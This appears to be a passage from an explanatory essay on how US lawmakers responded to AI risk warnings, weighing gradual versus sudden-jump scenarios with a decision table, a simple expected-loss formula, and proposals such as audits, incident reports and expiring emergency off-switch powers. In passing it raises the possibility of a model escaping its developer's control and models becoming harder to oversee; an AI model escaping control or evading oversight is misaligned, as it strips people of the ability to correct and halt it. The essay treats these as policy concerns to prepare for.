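The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation had more immediate effect than the incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, but most of the proposals came in the two days after he quit. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before and that it was "obviously a wake-up call". Sanger and Volz report that, until that week, many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres.

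But Congress had been in recess for much of the time between the two events, which may partly explain the delay. The incidents also made Coxon more believable. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Representative Josh Gottheimer cited it as a real warning sign. Earlier resignations and open letters hadn't had a comparable effect. Most likely, the incidents gave politicians something concrete to worry about, and the resignation gave them an occasion to talk about it.

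It is harder to tell whether the sudden-break framing mattered. Coxon used it when he warned of systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight". But he also had inside knowledge and had given up his job, and his message had spread widely online. Nobody can separate the effect of his wording from those other influences. Most of the bills that followed dealt with tests, audits, incident reports and off switches, which Congress could want whether it expected a sudden break or a series of accidents.

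An older test suggests that talk of extinction is not a reliable way to mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it hadn't produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger concerns them personally. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits the election campaign, in which candidates from both parties talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Fear of catastrophe could still explain much of the activity in Washington, because an issue can move a few dozen legislators without moving voters.

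Politicians who were alarmed by a warning could still be suspicious of the person who gave it. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that "this is scary stuff" and hoped to make progress on a bill about catastrophic risks. But he also shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own.

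### Political uses of the gradual picture

Talk of gradual change can also serve a political purpose. If AI is one more technology in a long series, existing laws may seem sufficient, and Congress can wait to see what goes wrong. Johnson's comparison with past technologies supported this conclusion. So did Sacks's demand that the companies stop asking for a regulatory approval process that would override product liability law, which lets people sue a manufacturer after its product harms them.

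Comparing AI to earlier inventions doesn't necessarily lead to light regulation, however. Some inventions are strictly regulated, so anyone making the comparison has to say which one they mean. Khanna wanted an agency for AI like the ones for aircraft and nuclear energy. An airline can't put a new type of aircraft into service and rely on lawsuits to deal with any harm afterwards.

Some politicians used both pictures. Johnson described AI as a technology like any other when he argued against emergency laws, but warned of a race that America could lose when he argued against a pause. Trump dismissed the catastrophe as a hoax but thought that whoever won AI would win everything. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a race can be decisive without endangering humanity. But if a lead of a few months could decide the balance of power, AI is hardly an ordinary technology, and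 ordinary safety rules may not be enough.

A focus on gradual, familiar harms can also draw attention away from larger ones, the reverse of the complaint in the Nature editorial. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for AI legislation to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. These are reasonable aims, but a government could achieve all of them without testing whether a model can escape its developer's control.

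Others argue that because AI develops gradually, institutions should grow along with it. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If so, it makes sense to start training auditors before anyone urgently needs them. This plan depends on continuity, which has been lacking. WilmerHale notes that the federal centre for testing AI has changed its name twice, and expects Congress to ask how changes of leadership and staff have affected its work.

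### Preparing for either outcome

A government has to choose its policy before it knows how AI will develop, so it can be wrong in two ways.

| | AI improves gradually | AI makes a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy built for a sudden break** | People lose years of useful technology, or governments pay for a race with no finish, while slower harms accumulate | The emergency powers work, but a few officials or companies may keep them afterwards |
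| **Policy built for gradual change** | Each rule arrives a little late, and people may give up control in steps that all seem reasonable | Serious, perhaps irreversible harm happens before the next audit |

The loss in the bottom right is potentially the worst, which is the main argument for preparing for a break that probably won't happen. Suppose for simplicity that each policy works perfectly in the world it was built for. Let *p* be the chance of a sudden jump, *L* the loss if a jump finds the government unprepared, and *C* the cost of needless restrictions if progress is gradual. It is better to prepare for a break when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

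*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If being unprepared for a sudden break would do 20 times as much harm as needless restrictions, the government should prepare for one whenever its probability, *p*, is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Cheney's 1 per cent threshold would follow if being unprepared did 99 times as much harm as needless restrictions.

This calculation makes the choice look easier than it is. Nobody knows *L* or *C*, and the policies don't work perfectly. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but governments that prepare for a sudden break with a crash programme to reach AGI first could make one more likely. A pause based on the same prediction would have the opposite effect on the danger.

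Governments can avoid part of the dilemma with measures that are useful in every cell of the table, such as regular access for independent evaluators. If AI improves gradually, the evaluators build up a record that shows where it is heading, and if it improves suddenly, people who understand the systems are already inside the company. Compulsory incident reports also reveal both slow trends and the first signs of something new. The Associated Press lists both measures among the leading proposals in Congress. Companies would lose some time and secrecy, which is a small loss if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

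Governments could also measure how much AI research still depends on people, which would help them detect an approaching intelligence explosion. Measuring how many important public decisions still depend on people would help them detect the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An emergency power to halt a model would be useful after either a sudden jump or an ordinary malfunction. Officials would find it harder to keep this power after the emergency if it expired after a few weeks unless the legislature renewed it.

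An off switch helps only if people can manage without the system. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule all its operations and dismisses everyone who used to do it. If the system fails suddenly, nobody can take over when the hospital switches it off, and if the schedules slowly get worse, nobody on the staff may know enough to notice. Keeping a few experienced schedulers would protect the hospital in both cases. But it would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong, so a hospital under pressure to save money would be tempted to let them go.
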